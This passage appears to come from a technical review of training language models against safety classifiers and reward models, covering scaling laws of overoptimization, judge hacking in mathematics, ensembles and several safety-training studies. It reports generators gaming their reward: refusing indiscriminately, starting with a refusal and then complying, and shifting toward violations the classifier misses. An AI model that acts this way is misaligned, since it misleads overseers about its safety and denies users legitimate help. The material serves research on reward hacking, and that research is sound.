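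Style alone can affect a verdict. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four guards, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, on 300 examples with known labels, and compared each guard's error rates on the original responses and on versions in other styles. The correct label stays the same, so any change in the error rates is due to the guard. In a narrower test by Lee and colleagues, adding an opinion, a claim of authority or a remark about the response itself to harmful WildGuardTest responses reversed at most 1.7% of Jev's harmful verdicts, and none of the confident ones.

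Ambiguous words can also cause errors. Lenin and colleagues found that an early HaloGuard wrongly flagged "coke" when it meant the drink and "shoot" when it meant taking photographs. Reasoning traces, which tend to be long and informal, are also hard to classify. On Qwen's hand-annotated set of reasoning and answers, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 59.3% and Qwen3Guard 84.0%.

PolyGuardPrompts provides the cleanest evidence on language because it contains the same 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages. Any drop in accuracy between languages must therefore come from the language or the translation. In Qwen's tests, WildGuard's F1 fell from 74.5% in English to 44.4% in Arabic, while Qwen3Guard's fell only from 78.4% to 77.2%. The multilingual version of HaloGuard missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi. If a generator were trained against that classifier in both languages,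 many more violations would go unpunished in Hindi.

Differences between topics can be larger still, but it is especially hard to tell whether they come from classifier errors or from differences in policy. Qwen built a Chinese test set of 4,038 responses on politically sensitive subjects, half of them harmful by Qwen's standard. Qwen3Guard scored 90.4% and WildGuard 17.7%, meaning WildGuard flagged only about a tenth of the responses that Qwen considers harmful. Qwen's policy has a category for political topics, and a developer whose policy lacks one might consider many of WildGuard's verdicts correct.

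### Accuracy and usefulness as a reward

A fixed set of responses from earlier generators cannot reveal gaming of the classifier, partly because the violations that training would favour may be too rare to appear in it. Suppose one in 10,000 of a generator's responses contains a certain kind of violation that the classifier misses. A set of 1,609 responses has only a 15% chance of containing one. A training run with 76,800 responses would contain about eight, even if training did not make them more common.

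F1 also pools responses to many prompts, while GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. A classifier can get a high F1 by recognising dangerous prompts, since these prompts lead to most of the harmful responses. Such a classifier would be useless as a reward because every response to a given prompt would get roughly the same score.

Lenin and colleagues found a similar result in the first version of HaloGuard, whose average F1 was 72.8%. They tested it on 332 pairs, each made up of a safe and a harmful response to the same prompt. The classifier flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. This suggests that its output depended almost entirely on the prompt. The pairs were hard because the harmful responses all began harmlessly.

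Their attempts to fix the problem show that the two abilities are only loosely connected. One early set of corrective examples raised the share of correctly judged pairs from 13.9% to 88% but the average F1 by only 0.16 points. Some of that improvement may have been spurious, because different generators had written the safe and harmful responses, and the classifier could have learned to tell them apart by style. In another experiment, a version that was better at detecting harm partway through a response had a lower F1 (76.3% instead of 81.0%), so a developer choosing by F1 would have picked the version that relied less on the response's content.

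Direct comparisons of static accuracy with training results are rare. According to Lee and colleagues, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* found that the depth of exploitation tracked the judge's accuracy, which supports the use of static tests, although that judge assessed answers to mathematics problems. Lee and colleagues' own results are evidence against relying on static tests. Jev and WildGuard had almost the same F1, but a second judge's scores showed signs of growing missed harm in one of two runs with WildGuard as the reward, while missed harm fell in nearly all the runs with Jev's probability as the reward. Two runs are too few to settle the matter. Converting Jev's probability into a pass/fail reward also worsened the outcome without changing the F1.

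Static accuracy also does not show whether training against a classifier will cause over-refusal. When Qwen trained a four-billion-parameter generator with its own highly rated classifier's verdicts as the only reward, the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% on a test made up mostly of harmful prompts. Many of those refusals were no doubt appropriate. But a safety test set counts a refusal as safe even when the request was harmless, so a classifier that labels every refusal safe is scored as correct each time.

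## Experiments in which the correct label is known

Gaming appears only when a generator trains against a surrogate, so measuring it requires reference labels throughout the run. For content policies, people have to provide those labels, which quickly becomes impractical. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts to draw one set of curves in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. At 25 seconds per response, one person would need about 87,000 hours, or more than 40 working years, to label them all. Generating and scoring them by machine took about 700 GPU-hours.

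Many researchers therefore study tasks other than safety, where a machine can check every output. In school mathematics, a program compares the final number with the known answer. General helpfulness has no known correct answers, so researchers treat one large model's scores as the true scores and train smaller models to imitate it. Both designs let them plot the gap between the proxy score and the true score at any point in optimisation.

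### A large model in the role of the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to score how well responses answered a prompt, and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair for the same prompt as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a generator with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty.

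As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting generator, two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the decline. Both differ between the two methods and between proxies. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.4, for example, best-of-12 would give the highest gold score, and best-of-1,400 would be no better than a single random response. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, so the KL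 divergence at the peak is about 14% of the KL divergence at which the gain is gone.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They concede that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the size of the proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so a bigger proxy mostly delayed and softened the decline. More training data also helped, but its effect on the coefficients followed no clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as much new data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times had no effect.

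A generator with six billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they suspect this result depends on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit found with one method is a poor guide to the right limit for the other.

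Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Fresh labels should then help, as when Sparrow's developers had people rate each improved version. If a developer divides the distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and trains a new proxy for each, the formula predicts a total gain of

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

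The last term is the benefit of relabelling. This calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances are additive. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption in repeated training.

### What later tests changed

The reinforcement-learning curve also fits training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When GPT-4's preferences were treated as correct, the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

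Gao and colleagues had not found a law for how the amount of data affects the gold score, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and the number of comparisons M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99.2% of the variance for the smallest proxy, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M.

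$\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment with the smallest proxy can't distinguish it from $\sqrt{\log M}$. The square root fit the results better for the larger proxies. Either way, extra labels bring sharply diminishing returns. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit in a simplified model where the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

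$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $p$ is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit, so they advise developers to let $K$ grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their experiments they selected or reweighted finished responses, and they name tests with trained generators and human preferences as future work.

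### School mathematics without the answer key

A gold model is also a language model and may share errors with its proxies. Mathematics problems with a single correct number avoid this. For *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang trained generators of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO against frozen language-model judges that could not see the correct answers. Each judge was asked whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was computed from its probabilities for "Yes" and "No", rescaled using a sample of labelled solutions. Many violation surrogates work the same way but predict violations instead of wrong answers, so a wrong answer that the judge accepts corresponds to a violation that the surrogate misses.

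The three-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of the 0.5-billion-parameter generator's answers to held-out problems before training and 91% after 150 steps, while the generator's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Accepted wrong answers therefore made up at most 57% of all answers before training and at least 66% afterward.

The table gives the results for this generator with seven judges. The last column is the depth of exploitation. To calculate it, Wang set a threshold that 80% of correct answers passed before training and measured how many wrong answers passed it. A depth of 0 means that no more wrong answers passed than at the start, and 1 means that all of them passed.

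| Judge | Judge AUC before training | Acceptance, start to step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 (start: 0.33) | Depth of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 0.57 to 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 0.60 to 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.829 | 0.59 to 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 0.60 to 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
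| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.759 | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 to 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.98 |

Judges that separated right from wrong answers better before training were exploited less deeply. Across all 12 combinations of generator and judge, the rank correlation between this separation, measured by AUC, and the depth of exploitation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge was exploited less deeply. Across families, size alone predicted depth poorly, and depth ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among the three judges with seven to eight billion parameters. Even the best judge eventually accepted about half of all wrong answers.

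The exploited answers were mostly fluent solutions with a single slip or a wrong set-up. In one, the 1.5-billion-parameter generator correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge scored this solution 0.82. A person skimming it could easily miss the error too.

Unlike the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy showed no clear rise before it fell. No combination gained more than 0.04 on the held-out problems, which is roughly the size of the sampling error. To test whether the judges were the cause, Wang repeated the training with the true labels as the reward. The accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter generator rose by 0.054, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.096. The 0.5-billion-parameter generator gained 0.022, which is compatible with no gain. The judge may therefore not explain the smaller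 generator's lack of progress, but it probably does explain the steep falls in accuracy, because accuracy was still 0.32 at step 150 when the true labels were used.

A developer watching the training samples could have missed all this, because the accuracy of the 0.5-billion-parameter generator's samples under the strongest judge rose from 0.23 to 0.47. But when Wang had the generator write only its most likely answer, accuracy barely changed. The samples were becoming more like the answer that was already most likely, so fewer of them were wrong by chance.

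Wang's results include evidence that exploitation does not depend mainly on how much stronger the judge is than the generator, though some researchers expect it to depend on this gap. Exploitation reached the chosen threshold 3.5 times sooner with the 0.5-billion generator under the 3-billion judge than with the 1.5-billion generator under the 7-billion judge, even though the first pairing has the larger gap in size and in measured skill. However, Wang says that 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's AUC.

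Wang acknowledges other limits. The study covers one task, one prompt and one training recipe without a KL penalty, and the judges answered without reasoning first. Each combination had only two to four runs, and the control with true labels had two per generator. The correlation treats the 12 combinations as independent although they share judges and generators. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code, ran the experiments and calculated the statistics under Wang's direction, and Wang reports having checked all the results.

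### Ensembles and their shared errors

If different surrogates make different errors, a generator should find it harder to exploit several at once. Coste and colleagues tested this in Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold model of seven billion parameters and ensembles of five proxies. The members of an ensemble saw the same training data in different orders and started from different random values in the final layer. Besides averaging the five scores, Coste and colleagues tried two cautious rules. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average:

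$$R = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

In another version of the experiment, 25% of the comparisons were mislabelled to imitate disagreement among human raters. With these noisy labels, final gold scores under best-of-n were up to about 75% higher for the ensembles than for single proxies on average. The gold score did not decline under either cautious rule up to n = 12,500, but it did decline under averaging when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

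In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion with human-labelled data. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, and turned each into five reward models. All 25 had almost the same accuracy on test data, but two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, including when they were wrong.

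Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs therefore worked better. In a summarisation task with best-of-n selection, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than the starting generator's in 90% of cases when this kind of ensemble was used, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. These figures may overstate how well all three methods worked, because the larger reward model was trained on the same human data. Evaluation with a separate language model that had not seen this data showed more overoptimisation after reinforcement learning.

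Even the more diverse ensembles failed when all members gave higher scores to the same superficial feature. In the human preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's responses did. On the summarisation task, the average length doubled. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can move the generator towards outputs unlike the ensemble's training data, where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction. A penalty for disagreement then has no effect. An ensemble could probably cancel out the random label errors in Coste and colleagues' experiments more easily than such shared biases.

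A disagreement penalty has little effect when the surrogates output violation probabilities, because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. Suppose five surrogates give a response violation probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.60. With $1-p$ as the reward, the average is 0.86 and the worst case is 0.40. The disagreement penalty with Coste and colleagues' preferred λ of 0.5 gives 0.83, hardly less than the average. Worst-case optimisation does respond to the one high probability, but it also responds to every surrogate's false alarms. If each surrogate wrongly flagged 5% of compliant outputs, and their false alarms were independent, at least one of the five would flag 23% of those outputs, and training would push the generator towards over-refusal.

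Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for scoring. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, such as several small output layers on one shared model, or a single model whose parameters are the average of several models' parameters. Members that share most of their parameters probably share more errors, the weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

### Stopping early, staying close and asking for help

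A developer who knows the proxy score at which the gold score peaks can stop training there. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) proposed constrained PPO for this purpose. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own method in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. In pilot runs, they trained generators against the proxy without a KL penalty and recorded the proxy score at which the gold score peaked. They then used the lowest of these scores as the limit. The final run raises the proxy score only up to this limit and otherwise keeps the KL divergence small, with a Lagrange multiplier to balance the two.

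With one proxy, such a limit can at best preserve the peak performance that unconstrained training would have reached and then lost. It can't make the proxy more accurate. Finding the peak also requires reference labels throughout the pilot runs, and the proxy was used to avoid collecting them. With several rewards, a constraint may not protect the goal that matters. In mathematics and programming experiments by Li and colleagues, correctness fell substantially under both constrained combinations and plain sums of rewards. Some generators trained to write correct, fast code produced programs that exited immediately without solving the problem.

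Dai and colleagues object that a limit on distance also holds the generator back where the proxy is reliable. Their own method keeps it near the proxy's training data instead. The proxy learns to score responses and, at the same time, to predict the next token of the responses it was trained on. Let $b(a \mid s)$ be its predicted probability of token $a$ after text $s$, and let $s'$ be the text with that token added. The training algorithm then estimates the value of choosing the token as

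$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[Q(s',a')] & \text{if } b(a \mid s) > 0,\\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. Training thus discourages tokens that the proxy's data would not contain and leaves the value of the others alone.

The reason for this is that the proxy is more accurate on responses that contain only supported tokens. Dai and colleagues paired responses from training with responses from the initial generator, and checked whether the proxy ranked each pair the same way as the gold model. It did so for 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens and for 58.1% when they did not, where guessing would give 50%. They report that their method prevented overoptimisation better than the alternatives they tried. The remaining errors are still considerable,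 since the proxy misjudges about a quarter of pairs even when all the tokens are supported. With a violation surrogate, a kind of violation that raters had often overlooked in the training data would count as supported, so the method would do nothing about it.

A developer can get better labels for the hardest cases instead of restricting the generator. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) treat the advantage in training as a question of which of two responses is better. They use a fast reward model for most pairs and send the pairs with high uncertainty to a stronger, slower judge. On reward-model benchmarks, this worked significantly better than sending the same number of pairs at random, and Xu and colleagues report that it also improved the trained generators. It doesn't help when a classifier misses a violation with high confidence,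 as Jev and the two guard classifiers did on WildGuardTest.

### From wrong answers to policy violations

In Wang's experiments, the small generator got two thirds of its answers wrong before training, so almost every batch contained wrong answers that the judge accepted. Policy violations are usually much rarer. If 1% of outputs violate a policy and the surrogate misses a tenth of those violations, only 0.8% of GRPO groups of eight contain a missed violation. At that initial rate, a run of 9,600 groups, like those of Lee and colleagues, would include only about 77 such groups. Gaming should therefore take longer to develop than in mathematics, although harmful training prompts produce far more violations than ordinary ones.

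Complying with a content policy is also easier than solving a hard problem. Being careful isn't enough to solve a hard problem, and the 0.5-billion-parameter generator made little progress even with true labels, so its easiest way to a higher reward was a convincing wrong answer. A generator can comply with a content policy by refusing, so one rewarded only for low violation scores will probably refuse too much before it learns to disguise violations. With a helpfulness reward, refusing is no longer an easy way to a high reward.

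The measurements would also be less clear than in mathematics. In a check of 300 accepted answers that Wang's program had marked as wrong, 5.7% of the markings were program errors, but Lee and colleagues' two annotators agreed only slightly better than chance about responses from late in training. Such disagreement could hide a difference of a few percentage points that is visible in mathematics, or create an apparent difference where none exists.

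Gao and colleagues' coefficients can't be used for a content policy, because they describe an average quality score without upper or lower limits, and because the KL divergence at the peak depends on the proxy, its data and the training method. The general shape of the curves is more likely to carry over, as is the finding that better judges are exploited less. But Wang limits that finding to general language models used without further training, whereas many violation surrogates are fine-tuned classifiers. Wang also cites research in which more accurate mathematics checkers were still exploited, especially after fine-tuning.

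One of Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments resembles applying a content policy more than the others do. Its reward model scored each summary separately on whether the source text supported it, much as a violation surrogate scores a single response. Generators trained against it wrote ever shorter summaries with fewer numbers in them. Every member of the ensemble gave such summaries higher scores, so ensembles brought little improvement. These scores were not necessarily wrong, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer opportunities for error. Training against a violation surrogate creates the same incentive for vague responses, and a reference evaluation that measures only violations would count the change as an improvement.

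## Safety training scored by a second judge

Content policies have no answer key, so researchers who study safety training often use a second judge instead. One surrogate supplies the reward. Other models label the generator's outputs, but their scores are not used in the reward. If the generator learns to exploit a weakness that only the first surrogate has, the other models' labels can reveal it.

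A second judge matters because a classifier can't detect the violations it misses. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) trained one model to disguise harmful requests and another to withstand them. Qwen3Guard supplied the safety reward and was also the default safety judge in the evaluation. They also compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's, but results judged by Qwen3Guard alone can't rule out that the models learned to exploit its errors.

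A second judge is still a weaker check than an answer key, because it raises false alarms of its own and can miss the same violations the surrogate misses.

### The Jev training runs

Lee and colleagues made 23 training runs with GRPO, each 300 steps long. Fifteen runs trained Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, and eight trained Qwen2.5 with seven billion. Of the 12,000 training prompts, 40% were harmful, 30% were borderline and 30% were ordinary instructions. The runs used six different rewards:

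| Reward | On harmful prompts | On other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 − p from Jev | Penalty for refusing |
| Probability and helpfulness | 1 − p from Jev | Penalty for refusing, plus a helpfulness rating |
| Pass/fail | 1 if Jev's p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | Penalty for refusing |
| Referral | 1 − p if Jev is at least 93% confident, otherwise a pass/fail verdict from GPT-4o mini | Penalty for refusing |
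| GPT-4o mini | Pass/fail verdict from GPT-4o mini | Penalty for refusing |
| WildGuard | 1 − p from WildGuard | Penalty for refusing, scored by WildGuard |

Lee and colleagues measured the results with two reference judges. Qwen3Guard labelled every response, and they counted only its "unsafe" label as a violation, not "controversial". The other judge, OpenAI's open-weight general model gpt-oss-120b, labelled all responses to harmful prompts.

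In this study, a miss is a response that a reference judge labels harmful and the training surrogate passes with at least 93% confidence (99% for WildGuard). The missed-violation rate and the missed share cover only responses to harmful prompts. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299. All values are percentages, and a semicolon separates two runs with the same settings.

| Generator and reward | All violations (Qwen3Guard) | Missed-violation rate (Qwen3Guard) | Missed-violation rate (gpt-oss) | Missed share (Qwen3Guard) |
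|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, probability | 10.3 → 3.0; 13.9 → 4.0 | 1.48 → 0.54; 1.74 → 1.30 | 0.70 → 0.44; 1.12 → 0.72 | 14.3 → 18.1; 12.5 → 32.1 |
| Same, weaker optimisation | 15.3 → 5.9; 15.4 → 5.9 | 1.69 → 1.04; 1.57 → 1.09 | 0.76 → 0.68; 0.82 → 0.94 | 11.1 → 17.6; 10.2 → 18.4 |
| Same, stronger optimisation | 10.8 → 2.5 | 1.91 → 0.77 | 0.97 → 0.34 | 17.7 → 31.2 |
| Llama, probability and helpfulness | 7.7 → 3.0; 13.2 → 1.7 | 1.25 → 0.47; 1.43 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.41; 0.84 → 0.45 | 16.1 → 15.2; 10.9 → 27.8 |
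| Llama, pass/fail | 17.1 → 16.5; 19.5 → 12.4 | 2.41 → 3.93; 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.42 → 1.98; 1.49 → 2.16 | 14.1 → 23.9; 10.3 → 30.2 |
| Llama, referral | 11.1 → 14.3; 15.0 → 11.6 | 1.58 → 2.59; 1.65 → 2.27 | 1.03 → 1.11; 0.92 → 1.19 | 14.2 → 18.1; 11.0 → 19.6 |
| Llama, GPT-4o mini | 13.5 → 10.3; 20.9 → 13.2 | 1.67 → 2.71; 2.17 → 2.60 | 1.03 → 1.17; 1.41 → 1.29 | 12.4 → 26.2; 10.4 → 19.8 |
| Llama, WildGuard | 8.8 → 0.4; 10.1 → 0.6 | 0.27 → 0.21; 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01; 1.18 → 1.54 | 3.1 → 55.2; 1.5 → 33.0 |
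| Qwen2.5, probability | 13.6 → 4.5; 13.0 → 3.7 | 1.62 → 1.19; 1.14 → 0.45 | 0.97 → 0.56; 1.43 → 0.45 | 11.9 → 26.4; 8.7 → 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5, probability and helpfulness | 12.5 → 2.5; 14.1 → 1.3 | 1.34 → 0.42; 1.02 → 0.03 | 0.99 → 0.45; 1.16 → 0.42 | 10.8 → 17.1; 7.2 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5, referral | 16.2 → 7.0; 16.1 → 7.7 | 1.46 → 0.80; 1.29 → 1.25 | 1.13 → 0.61; 1.27 → 0.84 | 9.0 → 11.6; 8.0 → 16.4 |
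| Qwen2.5, GPT-4o mini | 17.1 → 8.9; 19.3 → 6.6 | 1.58 → 1.45; 1.74 → 1.51 | 1.36 → 0.90; 1.61 → 1.03 | 9.2 → 16.3; 9.1 → 22.8 |

With Jev's probability as the reward on harmful prompts, the missed-violation rate fell in all 11 runs when judged by Qwen3Guard, and in 10 of them when judged by gpt-oss. Seven of the 11 falls were statistically significant. In the first Llama run, the rate fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. That is a 64% drop, but the other violations fell by 72%, so the share of violations that were missed rose from 14.3% to 18.1%. This share rose in nine of the 11 runs. A developer who tracked only this share would have suspected gaming in runs where the missed-violation rate had fallen.

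Training probably also removed violations that the surrogate missed, because the generator learned mainly to refuse harmful requests. A refusal replaces a violation whether or not the surrogate would have caught it. In the two runs with weaker optimisation, refusals made up 94.5% of the responses from late in training that both Jev and Qwen3Guard passed.

These results come from two fairly small generators, one training algorithm and usually two runs per setting. Lee and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices rather than all the parameters. They had not fixed their criterion for gaming, a significant rise in the missed-violation rate, before the runs. The reference judges agreed only moderately (κ of 0.56 to 0.62). Performance also swung widely within runs. One Llama generator rewarded by GPT-4o mini fulfilled 73% of HarmBench's harmful requests at step 100 and 1.7% at step 200, so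 a comparison of final generators can depend heavily on when training stopped.

In these runs and similar studies, models gamed the surrogate in three ways: they refused indiscriminately, worded responses as refusals while still complying, or shifted towards violations that the surrogate did not detect.

### Blanket refusal

If the reward doesn't penalize refusals, a generator can score well by refusing everything, even when the surrogate makes no errors. The clearest example is Qwen's safety training with its own guard classifier, Qwen3Guard. The generator, Qwen3-4B, can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. The guard-only reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. All the training prompts were harmful, so nothing in the reward discouraged refusals.

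The alternative, a hybrid reward, added a helpfulness score $h$ from a separate reward model:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe,}\\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal,}\\ h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A safe answer scores higher than a refusal unless its helpfulness is −5 or lower, and a refusal usually scores higher than an unsafe answer. Qwen deliberately left Qwen3Guard out of the final evaluation and instead used WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model, to judge safety. WildGuard also counted refusals. The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones.

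| In % | Start | Guard-only | Hybrid | Start, with reasoning | Guard-only, with reasoning | Hybrid, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe according to WildGuard | 64.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 59.0 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Safe according to Qwen3-235B | 47.5 | 99.7 | 86.5 | 43.8 | 99.7 | 83.4 |
| Refusals | 12.9 | 96.6 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 95.2 | 6.2 |
| Win rate on a general benchmark | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 16.6 |

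The guard-only reward produced near-perfect safety through refusals. If the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole test set, the generator refused about 2,135 prompts. Even if those included every harmful prompt, it must also have refused about 135 of the 210 harmless ones. The benchmark win rate fell only slightly, so ordinary tasks would not have revealed the problem.

The hybrid reward avoided this collapse and still raised the safety rate measured by WildGuard from about 60% to over 97%. Without reasoning, WildGuard classified 1.9% of the hybrid generator's responses as unsafe, while Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% as unsafe. Training had removed 95% of the unsafe responses according to WildGuard but only 74% according to Qwen3-235B. The hybrid generator rarely refused, so it must have responded to most harmful prompts in other ways, which are harder to judge than plain refusals. Taken literally,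 the hybrid formula also accepts "controversial" responses, unlike the guard-only reward.

Neither judge's results are conclusive. WildGuard has its own weaknesses, and Qwen3-235B is not fully independent of the reward because a version of it helped label Qwen3Guard's training data.

Over-refusal can arise without a learned surrogate. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues trained generators with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer or refuse questions about images. Their basic reward was a hand-written rule that searched each response for common refusal phrases and compared the result with a risk label for the prompt. On risky prompts, a refusal scored +3 and an answer scored -3. On harmless prompts, an answer scored +1.5 and a refusal scored -1.5.

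If a prompt is risky with probability $q$, refusing is better than answering by

$$6q - 3(1-q) = 9q - 3$$

points, so refusing pays whenever $q$ exceeds one third. In their basic training set, 36% of the prompts were risky. A generator that could not tell the two kinds apart would therefore have earned the most by refusing every prompt. On ambiguous prompts, which they added in some runs, the rule paid 2 points for refusing and only 0.5 for answering.

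Qwen3-VL-235B, a large model not used in this reward, classified 42.6% of the smallest generator's test responses and 18.3% of the largest generator's as reward hacking, a label that covered needless refusals and generic answers. A revised rule removed the bonus for refusing ambiguous prompts and gave credit for words shared with a reference answer. It lowered the rates to 25.5% and 11.9%, respectively.

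Adding a keyword check for image details then raised the rate by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points at every size, probably because generators could pass the check by naming objects. In a separate chart-reading task, Yao and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-235B check these details instead, and the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. That improvement is less convincing because the same model supplied part of the reward and judged the result.

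Lee and colleagues penalised refusals on harmless training prompts, but this did not reliably prevent over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, a test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. With the probability reward, Qwen2.5's refusal rate on this test rose from 17.9% to 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other, while Llama's fell from 28.7% to 25.6% and 15.7%. Adding the helpfulness rating gave mixed results. Qwen2.5 refused 70.2% of the prompts in one run and 26.6% in the other, and Llama refused 42.8% and 22.9%.

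The helpfulness rating did improve ordinary answers. With the probability reward alone, Llama's answers shrank from an average of 444 tokens to 183 and 283, and gpt-oss preferred them to the original generator's in only 22.7% and 34.1% of comparisons. Penalising refusals had evidently taught the generator to answer without making its answers good. Adding the rating raised the win rates to 59.4% and 53.2%.

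Other parts of a reward can also reduce helpfulness. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) mixed harmless prompts into training to prevent a collapse into refusals. Their safety reward was one minus the highest category score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a content classifier. In one version, the safety of the answers levelled off early while answers to harmless prompts became less helpful, which the safety score alone would not have revealed. They attribute this loss to an extra reward for exploring harmful ideas in the reasoning before the answer.

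### Refusal in form only

Lee and colleagues' reference judges gave different results for the two runs that used WildGuard as the reward. The missed-violation rate hardly changed when measured with Qwen3Guard. When measured with gpt-oss, it rose significantly in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%, and not significantly in the other, from 1.18% to 1.54%.

Most of the responses that account for this rise begin with a refusal and then provide what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such late responses unsafe, so a developer who used it as the only reference judge would have missed the problem.

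The generator still became safer overall, even according to gpt-oss. In the run with the significant rise, the share of violations that WildGuard missed went from 9.7% to 66.0%, which implies that total violations fell from about 9.8% of responses to about 3.0%. Training removed most of the violations that WildGuard detected but roughly doubled the ones it missed.

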